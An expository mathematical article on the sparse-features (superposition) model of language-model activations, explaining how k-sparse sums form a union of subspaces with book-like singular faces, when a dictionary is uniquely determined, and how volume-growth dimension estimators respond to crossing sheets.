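# Sparse features in superposition as a union of low-dimensional subspaces: which singular geometry in language models it predicts and what would contradict it

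## The sparse-features model and the claim that representations are not manifolds

The sparse-features model is a hypothesis about how large language models hold information while they process text. It treats every internal state as a sum of a few fixed directions, drawn from a list much longer than the number of dimensions available. Much of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network stand for, builds on this hypothesis. Since 2020, other papers have studied the geometric shape formed by language-model vectors and reported that it is not a manifold, meaning roughly that it does not look like flat space of one fixed dimension near each of its points. This finding is mostly compatible with the sparse-features model, because sums of a few directions out of many already form a shape that is not a manifold.

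### Activations as sparse sums

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its token embedding. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs. The network then carries one vector per position through a stack of layers that read from it and write to it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls this vector the residual stream. An activation is its value at a chosen layer and position, a list of d numbers, with d typically in the thousands. Activations also depend on the preceding words, so the activation at "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

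A feature is a property of the input that the network's state tracks, such as grammatical number or the mention of a particular bridge. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer three working ones without committing to any. They are more definite about how features appear in activation space: each feature has a fixed direction, and when several are present, their directions add up, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A familiar example is word-vector arithmetic, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

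Written out, with w₁, …, wₙ for the feature directions, the model is

x ≈ Σ aᵢwᵢ, summed over i in S, where S contains at most k features.

Here x is the activation, aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and S is the active set. The n directions are the columns of the dictionary matrix W. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) takes k to be much smaller than d, d much smaller than n, and n much smaller than the number of possible active sets. It also requires the strengths to be non-negative, which other versions of the model do not.

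In this model, only the step from feature strengths to activation is linear. The feature strengths themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, such as whether it mentions a bridge.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the crowding with colours in a plane. They represent three features in two dimensions by giving red the vector (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. A colour's vector is the sum of these, each multiplied by the amount of that primary. This reduces three amounts to two numbers, so some colours must share a vector. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0). White, with every primary at full strength, lands on the zero vector, as does black. If at most two primaries may be active at once, no two of the remaining colours share a vector, but the scheme can no longer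 represent salmon or white.

Reading a colour back out can also introduce error. The simplest method takes the inner product of the activation with each feature direction and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. Pure red gives readings of 1 for red and −1/2 for the other two, so the method recovers it exactly. Yellow (red and green at full strength) gives 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so the method finds the right two features but at half their true strength, an error called interference.

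Any such arrangement with more features than dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were always active, the networks represented the most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them, with some interference. Rarity makes this interference worth accepting. If features fire independently with probability p, two given features fire together with probability p², so halving p halves the value of storing a feature but quarters the collisions. A feature that fires alone also causes interference, but much of it is small enough for the ReLU to remove.

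The trade is far better in high dimensions than it looks in the plane. As Levine notes, the number of directions that fit into d dimensions with all pairwise inner products below a fixed small bound grows exponentially in d. The strengths can also be recovered using compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, if W changes the squared length of every vector with at most 2k non-zero entries by a fraction below 1/√2. Among all lists of strengths that produce a given activation, the true k-sparse list is then the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, and a standard optimisation program finds it. A random dictionary meets this condition with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k·log(n/k). The required dimension therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the total number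 of features.

A single layer of a network cannot run an optimisation program. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider a simpler task, in which each feature is either on or off and a single ReLU step must identify which are on. For the most evenly spread dictionaries, they prove that this works for every active set of up to order √d features. For randomly drawn active sets and dictionaries that are close to evenly spread, the limit rises to order d/log n.

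All of this assumes that the dictionary is known, but for a trained network it has to be estimated, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, small network that turns an activation into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as the sum of learned directions weighted by those strengths. Its training loss, as given in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), adds the squared rebuilding error to a penalty on the number of nonzero strengths or their total size. The learned directions are often easier to interpret than single neurons, but Levine leaves open whether an SAE recovers real features that the network uses or imposes a convenient new coordinate system. Theorems guarantee that the dictionary is unique, up to order and scale, when the strengths are exactly sparse and the active sets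 are well spread, but features in language models tend to occur together, so the guarantee does not apply.

The SAE-scaling paper and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) share a looser version of the model, in which each feature has its own low-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction. This allows features to trace curves.

### Manifolds, strata and singular points

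A manifold of dimension m is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood that can be deformed, without tearing or gluing, into an open ball of ordinary m-dimensional space. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold. A sheet of paper without its edges is a two-dimensional manifold, even when rolled up or creased, and so are the surfaces of a ball and a doughnut. The number m is the local dimension. For data, it is the number of independent directions in which the points extend near a given place.

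A figure eight fails the definition of a manifold only at its crossing. Removing any other point from a short stretch of the curve around it leaves two pieces, as it would on a line. Removing the crossing leaves four, which cannot happen with a piece of a line, disc or ball. The crossing is therefore a singular point, meaning that no neighbourhood of it looks like ordinary Euclidean space. *Topology of Word Embeddings* (Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius, 2020) applies the same test to surfaces. If two points on the surface of a doughnut are glued together, removing the glued point splits its neighbourhood into two pieces, whereas removing an ordinary point leaves its neighbourhood connected.

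Under the strict definition, points on the edge of the sheet of paper are also singular, because the area around each one looks like half a disc rather than a full disc. Mathematicians usually call a shape with this milder kind of singularity a manifold with boundary. The distinction between this case and the figure eight matters here because non-negative feature strengths produce flat pieces with edges.

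Three pages of a book that meet at the spine form a different kind of singularity. Each page is a sheet, but around a point on the spine three half-discs meet along a common line, which happens nowhere in a plane. Deleting a point of the spine doesn't reveal this singularity, because the pages stay connected along the rest of it. A finer check uses the points a small fixed distance away, which form a circle around a point in the middle of a page but three arcs with the same two endpoints around a point on the spine. Topologists call this set the link, and *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (2022) uses it to distinguish the pinch in a pinched doughnut from its other points. *Geometric anomaly detection in data* (2019) counts two manifolds joined along a shared piece among the simplest singular spaces, and observes that they arise naturally when one data set mixes several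 classes of observation.

The book is a stratified space, meaning that it splits into manifold pieces, called strata, that fit together along their edges. Its strata are the open pages and the spine. Strata can have different dimensions. *Scaffoldings and Spines* (2016) gives the example of a sphere cut by a plane at the equator and pierced by a line through both poles. Near the north pole, this space looks like a plane with a needle through it, two-dimensional along the surface and one-dimensional along the needle. The whole space splits into twelve strata: two halves of the sphere, two parts of the plane, four lengths of the line, the equator, the two poles and the centre.

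All of these notions apply only indirectly to real data. A vocabulary is a finite list of vectors, and a finite set of points has no interesting shape of its own. Calling it a manifold or a stratified space is a claim about an underlying set from which the points are sampled, possibly with noise, and that claim depends on the scale being examined.

### What to make of "not a manifold"

Jakubowski and colleagues made the first of the recent claims, arguing that in static word vectors, words with several meanings are singular points where separate regions of meaning touch. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that language-model embeddings form a stratified space whose pieces differ in dimension. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) built statistical tests and rejected the manifold hypothesis for the token embeddings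 of several open models. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025), written for mathematicians, presents this result as describing a stratified set and says the network becomes unstable near the set's singular points. It lists this among the possible causes of hallucination. Robinson and colleagues are more cautious about the shape, saying that their tests reject regularity but don't identify what structure the embeddings have instead.

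Other geometric findings do count against the strong claim that networks represent all their features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects circular, spiral and onion-like representations as counterexamples. Readers could easily mistake the claim that representations are not manifolds for another counterexample of this kind.

Sparse linear features do not give a linear set of vectors, and in most cases they do not give a manifold. In the colour example, suppose only one of the three primaries may be active at a time. The permitted vectors then form three rays from the origin, which is a singular point because deleting it leaves three pieces. If the strengths may also be negative, the rays become three lines through the origin. In general, as *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) sets out, the k-sparse vectors form a union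 of k-dimensional subspaces, each aligned with k of the coordinate axes. The sum of two k-sparse vectors usually has more than k non-zero entries, so it lies outside the union.

If a colour can mix two primaries, the colours at unlimited brightness fill the whole plane and there is no singular point. Singular geometry requires k to be small compared with d and the dictionary's pieces to stay separate.

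The sparse-features model predicts a geometric finding if the finding follows from the model's equation for nearly any dictionary of the stated size, so its absence would count against the model. Points where flat pieces cross are the obvious candidate. Even a predicted finding may support the model only weakly, because a rival account can predict the same thing. In the account of Jakubowski and colleagues, regions of meaning are glued together, and the result also fails to be a manifold, but for a quite different reason. Rejecting the manifold hypothesis is therefore not enough to distinguish the two accounts.

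A finding is compatible but not predicted if the equation permits both it and its opposite. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) gives a clear example. Researchers had found the days of the week arranged in a circle, in order, inside a language model. Superposition requires only that feature directions not interfere too much, so it allows this arrangement but doesn't predict it. Mendel argues that someone who knew every feature and when it fires, but not where its direction lies, would still be missing structure that the network probably uses.

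Finally, a finding is forbidden if no dictionary and no choice of strengths could produce it. The model forbids nothing unless both n and k are limited. If n can grow without limit, a dictionary can hold one direction per token, and every embedding becomes an exact one-feature sum. A comment under Mendel's essay makes the same point about SAEs with more directions than the vocabulary has tokens. If k can rise to d, any d independent directions can be combined to give every vector in the space. Lee and colleagues find a similar problem with the weak claim that networks represent some features as directions, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. They propose stating the network, layer, feature, inputs and tolerated error in advance. The sparse-features model also needs bounds on n and k.

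They also ask researchers to specify whether a claim is about how a representation forms or about whether the network's later computation uses it. Measurements of shape give evidence only about how it forms. Activations could closely match a union of flat pieces even if later layers ignored the directions that span those pieces, and only an intervention on the activations would reveal this.

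## How active feature sets form a union of subspaces, and where it is singular

The model's equation determines the set of possible activations without any data. The set is easiest to find in feature space, which has one axis for each of the n features. The matrix W then maps it into activation space. In the simplest version, feature strengths take any real value, any k features can be active together, and there is no noise. Real language models probably break all three assumptions, and each break changes the set's shape, in some cases enough to remove the singular points.

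### From active sets to flat sheets

For an active set S of k features, the lists of strengths that are zero outside S form a coordinate subspace, a flat k-dimensional piece of feature space that contains the k axes of S. With three features and k = 2, there are three such subspaces, arranged like the floor and two walls that meet in the corner of a room, each extended without limit. With n features there are C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k features from n.

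Multiplying by W maps each coordinate subspace onto the span of the k feature directions in S, which is also a flat subspace through the origin. The span has dimension k if those directions are linearly independent. Each span is a sheet, and the set of possible activations is the union of the sheets. Active sets with fewer than k features add no new sheets, because their activations already lie on the sheets of larger active sets.

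The number of sheets is enormous. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) applies SAEs to implicit neural representations, networks that store a signal as a function of its coordinates. Its dictionary has n = 4,096 learned directions, with k = 32 active at a time. This is small by the standards of language-model SAEs, but it allows about 10⁸⁰ active sets. If activations were spread evenly over these sets, a sample of a billion would almost certainly contain no two from the same sheet.

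Signal processing researchers developed this picture to reconstruct signals from limited measurements. Traditional sampling theory assumes that a signal lies in one known subspace. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Eldar and Mishali, 2008) assumes only that it lies in one of many subspaces. Reconstructing the signal then requires identifying its subspace before finding its position there. For a language model, this means finding which features are active and then how strongly.

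Eldar and Mishali also cover features that span more than one direction. They start with m subspaces, possibly of different dimensions, and let a signal be a sum of vectors from any k of them. The non-zero strengths then come in fixed blocks, which reduces the number of sheets. Twelve strengths with any four active give 495 four-dimensional sheets, but if the twelve form six pairs and two pairs are active at a time, there are only 15. A sheet's dimension is the sum of the dimensions of its active features, so sheets can differ in dimension even when the number of active features is fixed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* models language-model activations in this block form.

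### Where sheets cross

Two sheets with active sets S and T meet at least in the span of the feature directions in S ∩ T. If the directions in S ∪ T are linearly independent, the sheets meet nowhere else. A linear dependence among those directions makes the overlap larger. The extra overlap is an accidental crossing, because it comes from how the directions fit into d dimensions rather than from shared features.

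With k = 2, five generic directions in four dimensions give no accidental crossings. One example is the four coordinate axes and the diagonal (1, 1, 1, 1), any four of which are linearly independent. The ten pairs of features give ten planes, which form 45 pairs of planes. In 30 of these, the planes share a feature and meet only in that feature's line. For example, the plane of features 1 and 2 contains the vectors whose last two coordinates are zero, and the plane of features 1 and 5 contains the vectors (a + b, b, b, b). A vector in both planes must have b = 0, so it lies on the first axis. In the other 15, the planes share no feature and meet only at the origin, which is possible for two planes in four dimensions but not in three. For example, features 1 and 2 give (a, b, 0, 0), and features 3 and 4 give (0, 0, a, b). Each feature belongs to four pairs, so four planes pass through each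 of the five feature lines.

Eight directions in three dimensions, again with k = 2, give planes that cross even when they share no feature. There are 28 planes and so 378 pairs, and each pair meets in a line because all the planes pass through the origin. In 168 pairs, the line belongs to a shared feature. The other 210 pairs share no feature, and for generic directions they meet in 210 new lines. Every non-zero activation on a new line has two possible active sets with no feature in common. For example, suppose the eight directions include the three axes and the diagonal (1, 1, 1). The vector (1, 1, 0) is then both feature 1 plus feature 2 and the diagonal feature minus feature 3, and the activation alone doesn't determine which pair produced it. Counting planes does distinguish the new lines from the feature lines, since seven planes pass through each feature line and only two through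 each new line.

### When an activation determines its active set

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Every activation determines its k-sparse list of strengths exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. If two different k-sparse lists a and b give the same activation, then W(a − b) = 0. Since a − b has at most 2k non-zero entries, this is a dependence among at most 2k directions. Conversely, given any dependence among at most 2k directions, moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation leaves two k-sparse sums that give the same activation. A spark above 2k also rules out accidental crossings, so two sheets meet only in the span of their shared features.

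In the four-dimensional example, the spark is 5, just above 2k = 4. In three dimensions, any four vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 4 and any choice of eight directions would have the same ambiguity.

In d dimensions the spark is at most d + 1, so uniqueness needs d to be at least 2k, which is usually enough. *Democratic Representations* (2014) notes that the spark reaches its maximum with probability one if the entries of W are independent continuous random numbers. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary with d at least 2k meets the condition, because the exceptions are the zeros of a single polynomial in the entries of W. With d in the thousands and k in the tens or hundreds, an accidental crossing would require a special relation among those entries.

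Training can still produce linearly dependent feature directions. If "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" each had a feature direction, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave exactly "queen", those four directions would be linearly dependent. An activation with "king" and "woman" active would then be the same as one with "queen" and "man" active. A dictionary with directions for royalty and gender instead avoids this dependence. Checking a large dictionary for such dependences is hard in general. *Full Spark Frames* (Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon, 2011) proves that testing whether a matrix has the maximum spark is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every matrix.

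Spark also ignores near misses. Two sheets may share only the origin and still run almost parallel, so that a small error moves an activation from one to the other. Blumensath (2018), in *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces*, uses a condition that measures this. It requires constants α and β, both positive, such that

α‖a − b‖² ≤ ‖W(a − b)‖² ≤ β‖a − b‖²

for all k-sparse lists a and b. The requirement that α be positive is equivalent to uniqueness, and the size of α limits the damage from errors. If an activation contains an error of length e, choosing the nearest point of the union recovers the strengths to within 2e/√α. The compressed-sensing condition that W change squared lengths by a fraction below 1/√2 makes α greater than 0.29, which keeps the error in the strengths below 4e.

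All of this assumes the dictionary is known. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the activations alone determine it, up to the order and scale of its directions, if the spark is above 2k and there are enough activations. Any other dictionary of the same size that also represents the activations as k-sparse sums must then have the same directions, up to order and scale. Order and scale can't be recovered because renumbering the features, or doubling a direction and halving its strengths, leaves every activation unchanged. For a given dictionary, k + 1 activations with random strengths from each active set are enough with probability one, which comes to 30 activations in the four-dimensional example.

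In the proof, if one active set supplies enough activations, at least k of them must also share an active set in the rival dictionary, so the two dictionaries have that sheet in common. A lemma then shows that the full collection of sheets determines the feature directions. Each feature's line is the intersection of all the sheets that contain it, which are planes when k = 2. Someone who could observe all these intersections could therefore recover the dictionary without training an SAE.

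Observing every crossing is impractical, since k + 1 activations per active set comes to more than 10⁸¹ with 4,096 directions and 32 active features. Garfinkle and Hillar weaken the requirements by allowing noise and using only some of the active sets. If the features are arranged in a ring and only runs of k neighbours are active, n active sets are enough. In the four-dimensional example, that means five planes and 55 activations. But their bound still requires more than (k − 1)·C(n, k) activations from each set, which is impractical for k = 32. In small simulations, recovery usually succeeded with a small fraction of that number. Both papers give only sufficient conditions, so a smaller sample might also determine the dictionary.

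### Strata and the shape near each point

Assume from here on that the spark is above 2k. The union then splits into strata, one for each set of at most k features. Each stratum contains the activations in which exactly those features are active, and its dimension is the number of active features. The four-dimensional example has 16 strata: the origin, five feature lines without the origin, and ten planes without their feature lines. In general, the number of strata is C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k), which Ivanitskiy and colleagues use to count the patterns of active features.

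The strata fit together because, as one feature's strength shrinks to zero, the activation approaches the stratum of a smaller active set. Olikier, Gallivan and Absil (2023), in *First-order optimization on stratified sets*, build this into their definition of a stratified set. They sort the strata into levels and require the limit points of each level to be that level together with all the lower ones. They prove that the k-sparse vectors with non-negative entries meet this definition. Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, instead use "strata" for the overlapping manifolds themselves, which here would be the ten whole planes.

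The shape of the union near an activation depends on how many features are active there. Call that number s. A small change in the strengths cannot switch off an active feature, because that would take a move at least as large as the feature's strength. Every nearby point therefore keeps all s features active and has room for up to k − s others. The s active strengths can vary freely, while the other n − s form a list with at most k − s non-zero entries. Near this activation the union looks like

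ℝˢ × {(k − s)-sparse vectors in ℝⁿ⁻ˢ}.

*Restricted normal cones and sparsity optimization with affine constraints* (Bauschke, Luke and colleagues, 2012) proves this in feature space and gives a radius within which it holds. Within a distance of the point equal to its smallest active strength, the union includes only the coordinate subspaces that contain the active set. Multiplying by W stretches or shrinks this region, but its radius in activation space is at least √α times the smallest active strength.

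If s = k, no other feature can become active, and the union is ordinary k-dimensional space near the activation. If s = k − 1, any one of the n − k + 1 inactive features can become active. Each adds a line, so the union looks like ℝᵏ⁻¹ multiplied by n − k + 1 lines that cross at a point. This means n − k + 1 sheets meet along a shared face of dimension k − 1. In the four-dimensional example, these sheets are the four planes that meet at each feature line. With 4,096 directions and 32 active features, 4,065 sheets would meet along each face. Each sheet continues on both sides of the face, so 2(n − k + 1) half-sheets meet there, like pages at the spine of a book.

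Only two pages can meet along a spine in an ordinary piece of k-dimensional space, so these activations are singular whenever n is larger than k. Activations with fewer than k − 1 active features are also singular, because each has singular activations with k − 1 active features arbitrarily close to it, which cannot happen around a point where the union is a manifold. Bauschke and colleagues find the same division using a notion of regularity from optimisation, under which the k-sparse set is regular exactly at the vectors with k non-zero entries.

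The singular points therefore fill the faces of dimension k − 1, which have no volume within the sheets. If every activation had exactly k active features with continuously varying strengths, practically none would lie on a face. Many could still be close to one, because the distance to the nearest face in feature space is the strength of the weakest active feature. A test that uses neighbourhoods wider than this distance will include parts of several sheets.

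All these singularities are conical, meaning that near each one the union consists of straight segments starting from it. *Gradient Support Projection Algorithm for Affine Feasibility Problem with Sparsity and Nonnegativity* (2014) describes the directions d in which one can move from a k-sparse vector x and stay in the set of k-sparse vectors. For these directions, x + μd is k-sparse for every number μ, so the whole line through x in direction d lies in the set.

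Flat sheets cannot form a cusp. The curve y² = x³ has a cusp at the origin, where two branches leave in the same direction and separate only gradually. Two flat sheets that leave a point in the same direction share the entire line in that direction; otherwise they separate at a constant rate. Bauschke and colleagues measure this separation with the Friedrichs angle, the smallest angle between two subspaces after removing what they have in common. This angle is never zero. Flat sheets therefore always cross at a positive angle, but Martinez and colleagues have to assume this because their strata may be curved. The angle can still be tiny, and in a finite sample such a crossing could look like a cusp.

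Only the origin can be an isolated singular point, meaning one with only regular points around it. Multiplying an activation by a positive number scales all its strengths together and leaves its active set unchanged, so if a nonzero activation is singular, every point on the ray from the origin through it is singular too. By contrast, the crossing of a figure eight is isolated, and so are the single glued points in some accounts of ambiguous words. The origin is isolated only when k = 1, because for larger k, lines of singular points meet there.

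### How the assumptions change the shape

SAEs commonly use non-negative strengths. The one in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, applies ReLU to its codes. Each sheet then shrinks to the wedge between its feature directions, so a plane becomes a sector. Along a face with k − 1 active features, n − k + 1 half-sheets meet, and none of them continues on the other side. A single half-sheet would end there, two would join into one creased sheet, which is still a manifold, and three or more would form a book. When two of the three primaries can mix, the colour example has no singular point because exactly two half-sheets meet along each ray.

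Non-negative strengths also make uniqueness easier to achieve. Two different lists can give the same activation only if the dictionary has a dependence with at most k positive and at most k negative coefficients. The three colour directions add up to zero, so their spark is only 3. But this dependence cannot make any colour ambiguous when at most two primaries are active, because all three of its coefficients are positive. For the eight directions in three dimensions, at most 70 of the 210 accidental crossings remain, one for each group of four directions, and each shrinks to a ray. Some must remain, because the sectors trace arcs on a sphere around the origin, and joining every pair of eight points on a sphere produces at least 18 crossings. The "king" and "queen" ambiguity also remains, because its dependence has two positive and two negative coefficients.

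The number of active features may also vary. If it is always exactly k and all strengths vary continuously, almost every activation has local dimension k. If some tokens activate five features and others fifty, some of the data fall on lower-dimensional strata. Near an activation with five active features, the union still includes higher-dimensional sheets, but if few nearby activations lie on them, the data there extend in only five directions, so the sample has several local dimensions. An SAE with a fixed k, like the one in *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them*, reconstructs every activation with the same number of features, whether or not the number active in the network is fixed.

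The crossings disappear if every active strength has a size of at least ε. No active strength can then shrink to zero, so no stratum reaches the one below it, and the union breaks into separate pieces. An inequality in Bauschke and colleagues shows that, in feature space, two lists of strengths are at least √2·ε apart if each has an active feature that the other lacks, and at least ε apart if one active set contains the other. In the four-dimensional example with exactly two active features, each of the ten planes loses a strip along both of its feature lines and splits into four corner pieces, for 40 in all. These pieces don't touch, and their only irregular points are on their own edges. At scales much larger than ε, they still look like ten crossing planes.

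If each feature is either off or on at one fixed strength, the flat pieces reduce to isolated points, and the local dimension is zero everywhere. The four-dimensional example becomes 16 points when up to two features can be active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume fixed-strength features in their theorems because arbitrarily weak features would make the active set impossible to recover.

Some features in language can never be active together, such as one for "this token is a comma" and one for "this token is a digit". The permitted combinations can be represented by a simplicial complex, a collection of sets that contains every subset of each of its members. It can be drawn with a point for each feature, an edge for each permitted pair and a filled triangle for each permitted triple. Including every subset is reasonable when feature strengths can fade to zero, because an active set then becomes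 smaller as features fade. *Moment-angle complexes, monomial ideals, and Massey products* attaches to each set in the complex the coordinate subspace of vectors that are zero outside that set. *Permutohedral complex and complements of diagonal subspace arrangements* (2025) describes a one-to-one match between simplicial complexes and the regions that remain after removing coordinate subspaces from ordinary space. A rule about which features can combine therefore determines an arrangement of coordinate subspaces, and the arrangement determines the rule.

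With such restrictions, only the maximal permitted sets that contain an activation's active set determine the shape of the union near that activation. The number of sheets at a face is then at most n − k + 1. Maximal sets of different sizes give sheets of different dimensions. If only one maximal set contains an active set and strengths can be negative, the union is flat near activations with that active set, however few features are active.

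Restricting which features can be active together can even make the whole union a manifold. If the five directions of the four-dimensional example are arranged in a ring, only neighbours can be active together, and strengths are non-negative, then each feature ray borders exactly two sectors. The five sectors join edge to edge around the origin and form a crumpled plane with no singular points. If strengths can also be negative, the same five pairs give five full planes that cross along the feature lines. Sparse linear features therefore produce singular geometry only if they also occur in enough different combinations.

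Allowing features to combine only with their neighbours on a ring can also restore uniqueness, as an example from Garfinkle and Hillar shows. Their dictionary has the five coordinate axes of five-dimensional space and a sixth direction, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). If any two features can be active together (k = 2), the dictionary is ambiguous, because feature 1 plus feature 3 equals feature 6 minus feature 5. Every such ambiguity needs two of the features 1, 3 and 5 to be active together. If the six features form a ring in numbered order and only neighbours combine, no two of these three are ever active together, and the data determine the dictionary.

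Activations may also contain a constant vector b, so that x = b + Σ aᵢwᵢ. This offset moves the union without changing its shape, so the sheets all pass through b and the singular rays start there instead of at the origin. Subtracting the average activation, a common first step before training an SAE, doesn't usually move that point back to the origin, because with non-negative strengths the average includes each feature's average contribution as well as b.

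The position of that point matters when activations are rescaled to a standard length, as many language models do before a layer reads the residual stream. Comparing vectors by angle has the same effect. If the sheets pass through the origin, rescaling shrinks each ray to a point on a sphere and lowers the dimension of every sheet by one. The ten planes of the four-dimensional example become ten great circles, and each feature line becomes two opposite, isolated singular points where four circles cross. If k is 3 or more and all combinations are allowed, the singular faces still have at least one dimension after rescaling, so their points are not isolated. If there is an offset, rescaling generally bends the singular rays into arcs instead of shrinking them to points.

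Noise hides all of these shapes at small scales. Martinez and colleagues model each data point as a point on a stratified space plus Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. Any such noise spreads the data through all d dimensions, so the sheets show up only at scales larger than the noise. This condition is demanding in high dimensions, because noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a typical length of σ√d, or 64σ when d = 4,096. Two sheets that differ only in a feature much weaker than this are hard to tell apart by distance alone. Martinez and colleagues also assume the same noise level around every stratum, so that differences in local spread come from the geometry. If a language model's activations were noisier around some sheets than others, the noisier sheets could appear to have more dimensions than they do.

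## What dimension estimators read from a union of subspaces

Researchers can't observe a trained network's sheets directly, so they estimate dimension from a finite set of vectors, usually by counting how many lie within a given distance of a chosen one. If the vectors lie on a union of sheets, the rate at which this count grows with distance can change in ways that look like curvature or a change of dimension. With as many sheets as a language model would need, the counts hardly depend on any single sheet.

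### The volume growth curve

On a flat sheet of dimension m, the volume within distance r of a point is proportional to rᵐ. If data points cover the sheet evenly, the number within distance r is also proportional to rᵐ, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line of slope m. This plot is the volume growth curve, and its slope estimates the local dimension.

Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, use the curve to estimate curvature as well. For a small ball in a curved space of dimension m,

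log v = log K + m log r − R r² / (6(m + 2)) + smaller terms.

Here v is the volume of the ball, K is a constant, and R is the scalar curvature. A small ball holds more volume than a flat ball of the same radius if R is negative, and less if R is positive. A straight line fitted to the curve gives m and log K. The estimate of R is then the average, over the fitted points, of 6(m + 2)/r² times the height of the line above the curve. This estimate is usually negative if the curve bends upward along its length.

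In tests on shapes with known dimension and curvature, the method's median estimated dimension was 0.98 for a circle, 1.97 for a sphere and 1.91 for a flat disc, close to the true values of 1, 2 and 2. The curvature estimates were much less reliable. For the flat disc, where the true curvature is 0, a quarter of the estimates fell below −65 and another quarter above 117.

The result also depends on which neighbours enter the fit. The nearest few give noisy counts, and the farthest may belong to another part of the space, so Robinson, Dey and Sweet fit only a middle band. They found that the right band is sensitive to the curve. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) recorded about 4,500 internal vectors from a network that plays a simple video game. When they fitted all neighbours at distances between 40 and 60, the local dimensions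 ranged from 6 to 45, apart from some vectors with too few neighbours to fit. When they fitted a fixed range of neighbour counts, from 50 to 90, almost none exceeded 21.

Noise also changes the slope. It hides a surface's shape only at small scales, so the slope starts high and falls as the ball grows. Robinson and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for what they call a fibre bundle, here a manifold thickened by noise of limited size. They count any significant change in slope as evidence against a manifold, and a significant increase as evidence against the thickened manifold too.

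### When a second sheet enters the ball

A union of sheets can produce such an increase. Take a point on one k-dimensional sheet and suppose that a second sheet, also k-dimensional and equally dense, passes at distance δ. A ball of radius r around the point contains part of the first sheet, with volume proportional to rᵏ. Once r exceeds δ, it also cuts the second sheet. By Pythagoras, that cut is a k-dimensional ball of radius √(r² − δ²), so the count is proportional to

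rᵏ + (r² − δ²)^(k/2) for r > δ.

The slope is k until the second sheet enters. Far beyond δ, the two terms are almost equal and the slope is again close to k. In between, the slope must exceed k somewhere, because the count goes from covering one sheet to covering both.

For example, if two lines cross at 30 degrees, a point on one line, one unit from the crossing, is sin 30° = 0.5 from the other line. The slope is 1 up to r = 0.5. Between r = 0.5 and r = 1, the count grows by a factor of 3.73, which gives a mean slope of 1.9. Between r = 1 and r = 2, the mean slope falls to 1.08. Someone who fitted only the middle range would conclude that the two lines were nearly two-dimensional.

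Robinson, Dey and Sweet call such a change of slope a knee. They treat it as a clear sign that a space is not a manifold, and they explain it as the ball reaching a region of higher or lower dimension. This happens in their test case, which joins a circle, a disc and a solid ball. The crossing lines also have a knee, although both lines have dimension 1. Similarly, if every activation has exactly k active features, all the sheets have dimension k, and knees come from sheets entering the ball without any change of dimension.

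The count also contains no information about angle. A parallel line at distance 0.5 would produce the same curve as the crossing line, and so would two nearby layers of one smoothly folded surface, if the ball is small compared with the fold. A right-angled corner in a single line also bends the curve upward, even though such a line is a manifold. This is why Robinson and colleagues interpret a rejection in their 2025 test as evidence of either a singularity or high curvature.

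Comparing the knee at several points can distinguish a crossing from a near miss. As the point approaches a crossing, δ shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so the knee moves to smaller radii. If the sheets are parallel, the knee stays at the same radius. In the sparse-features model with perpendicular directions, swapping the weakest active feature for an inactive one leads to a sheet at a distance equal to that feature's strength. Activations whose weakest active feature is weaker should therefore have knees at smaller radii, provided there are enough samples to detect them.

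The knee disappears at the crossing. Both lines pass through the centre of the ball, so the count is twice that of a single line at every radius and the slope is exactly 1. The same happens at the singular points of any union of k-dimensional sheets. Close to such a point the union is a cone, so the volume grows as the k-th power of the radius. The extra sheets increase the constant K but leave the slope at k. A denser patch of an ordinary sheet would have the same effect.

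Curry and Speranzon (2026), in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, saw this in a simulation with points scattered over a square room and an attached winding corridor. For a point in the middle of the corridor, the slope, which estimates local dimension, began at 1 and rose at a radius of about 0.3, when the ball around the point reached the room. The junction of room and corridor is singular, but the slope there was close to 2, as it was in the middle of the room. They note that local-dimension estimates can miss such critical points. HADES, a method designed to detect singularities, located them accurately in these two-dimensional examples but did not scale well to high-dimensional data.

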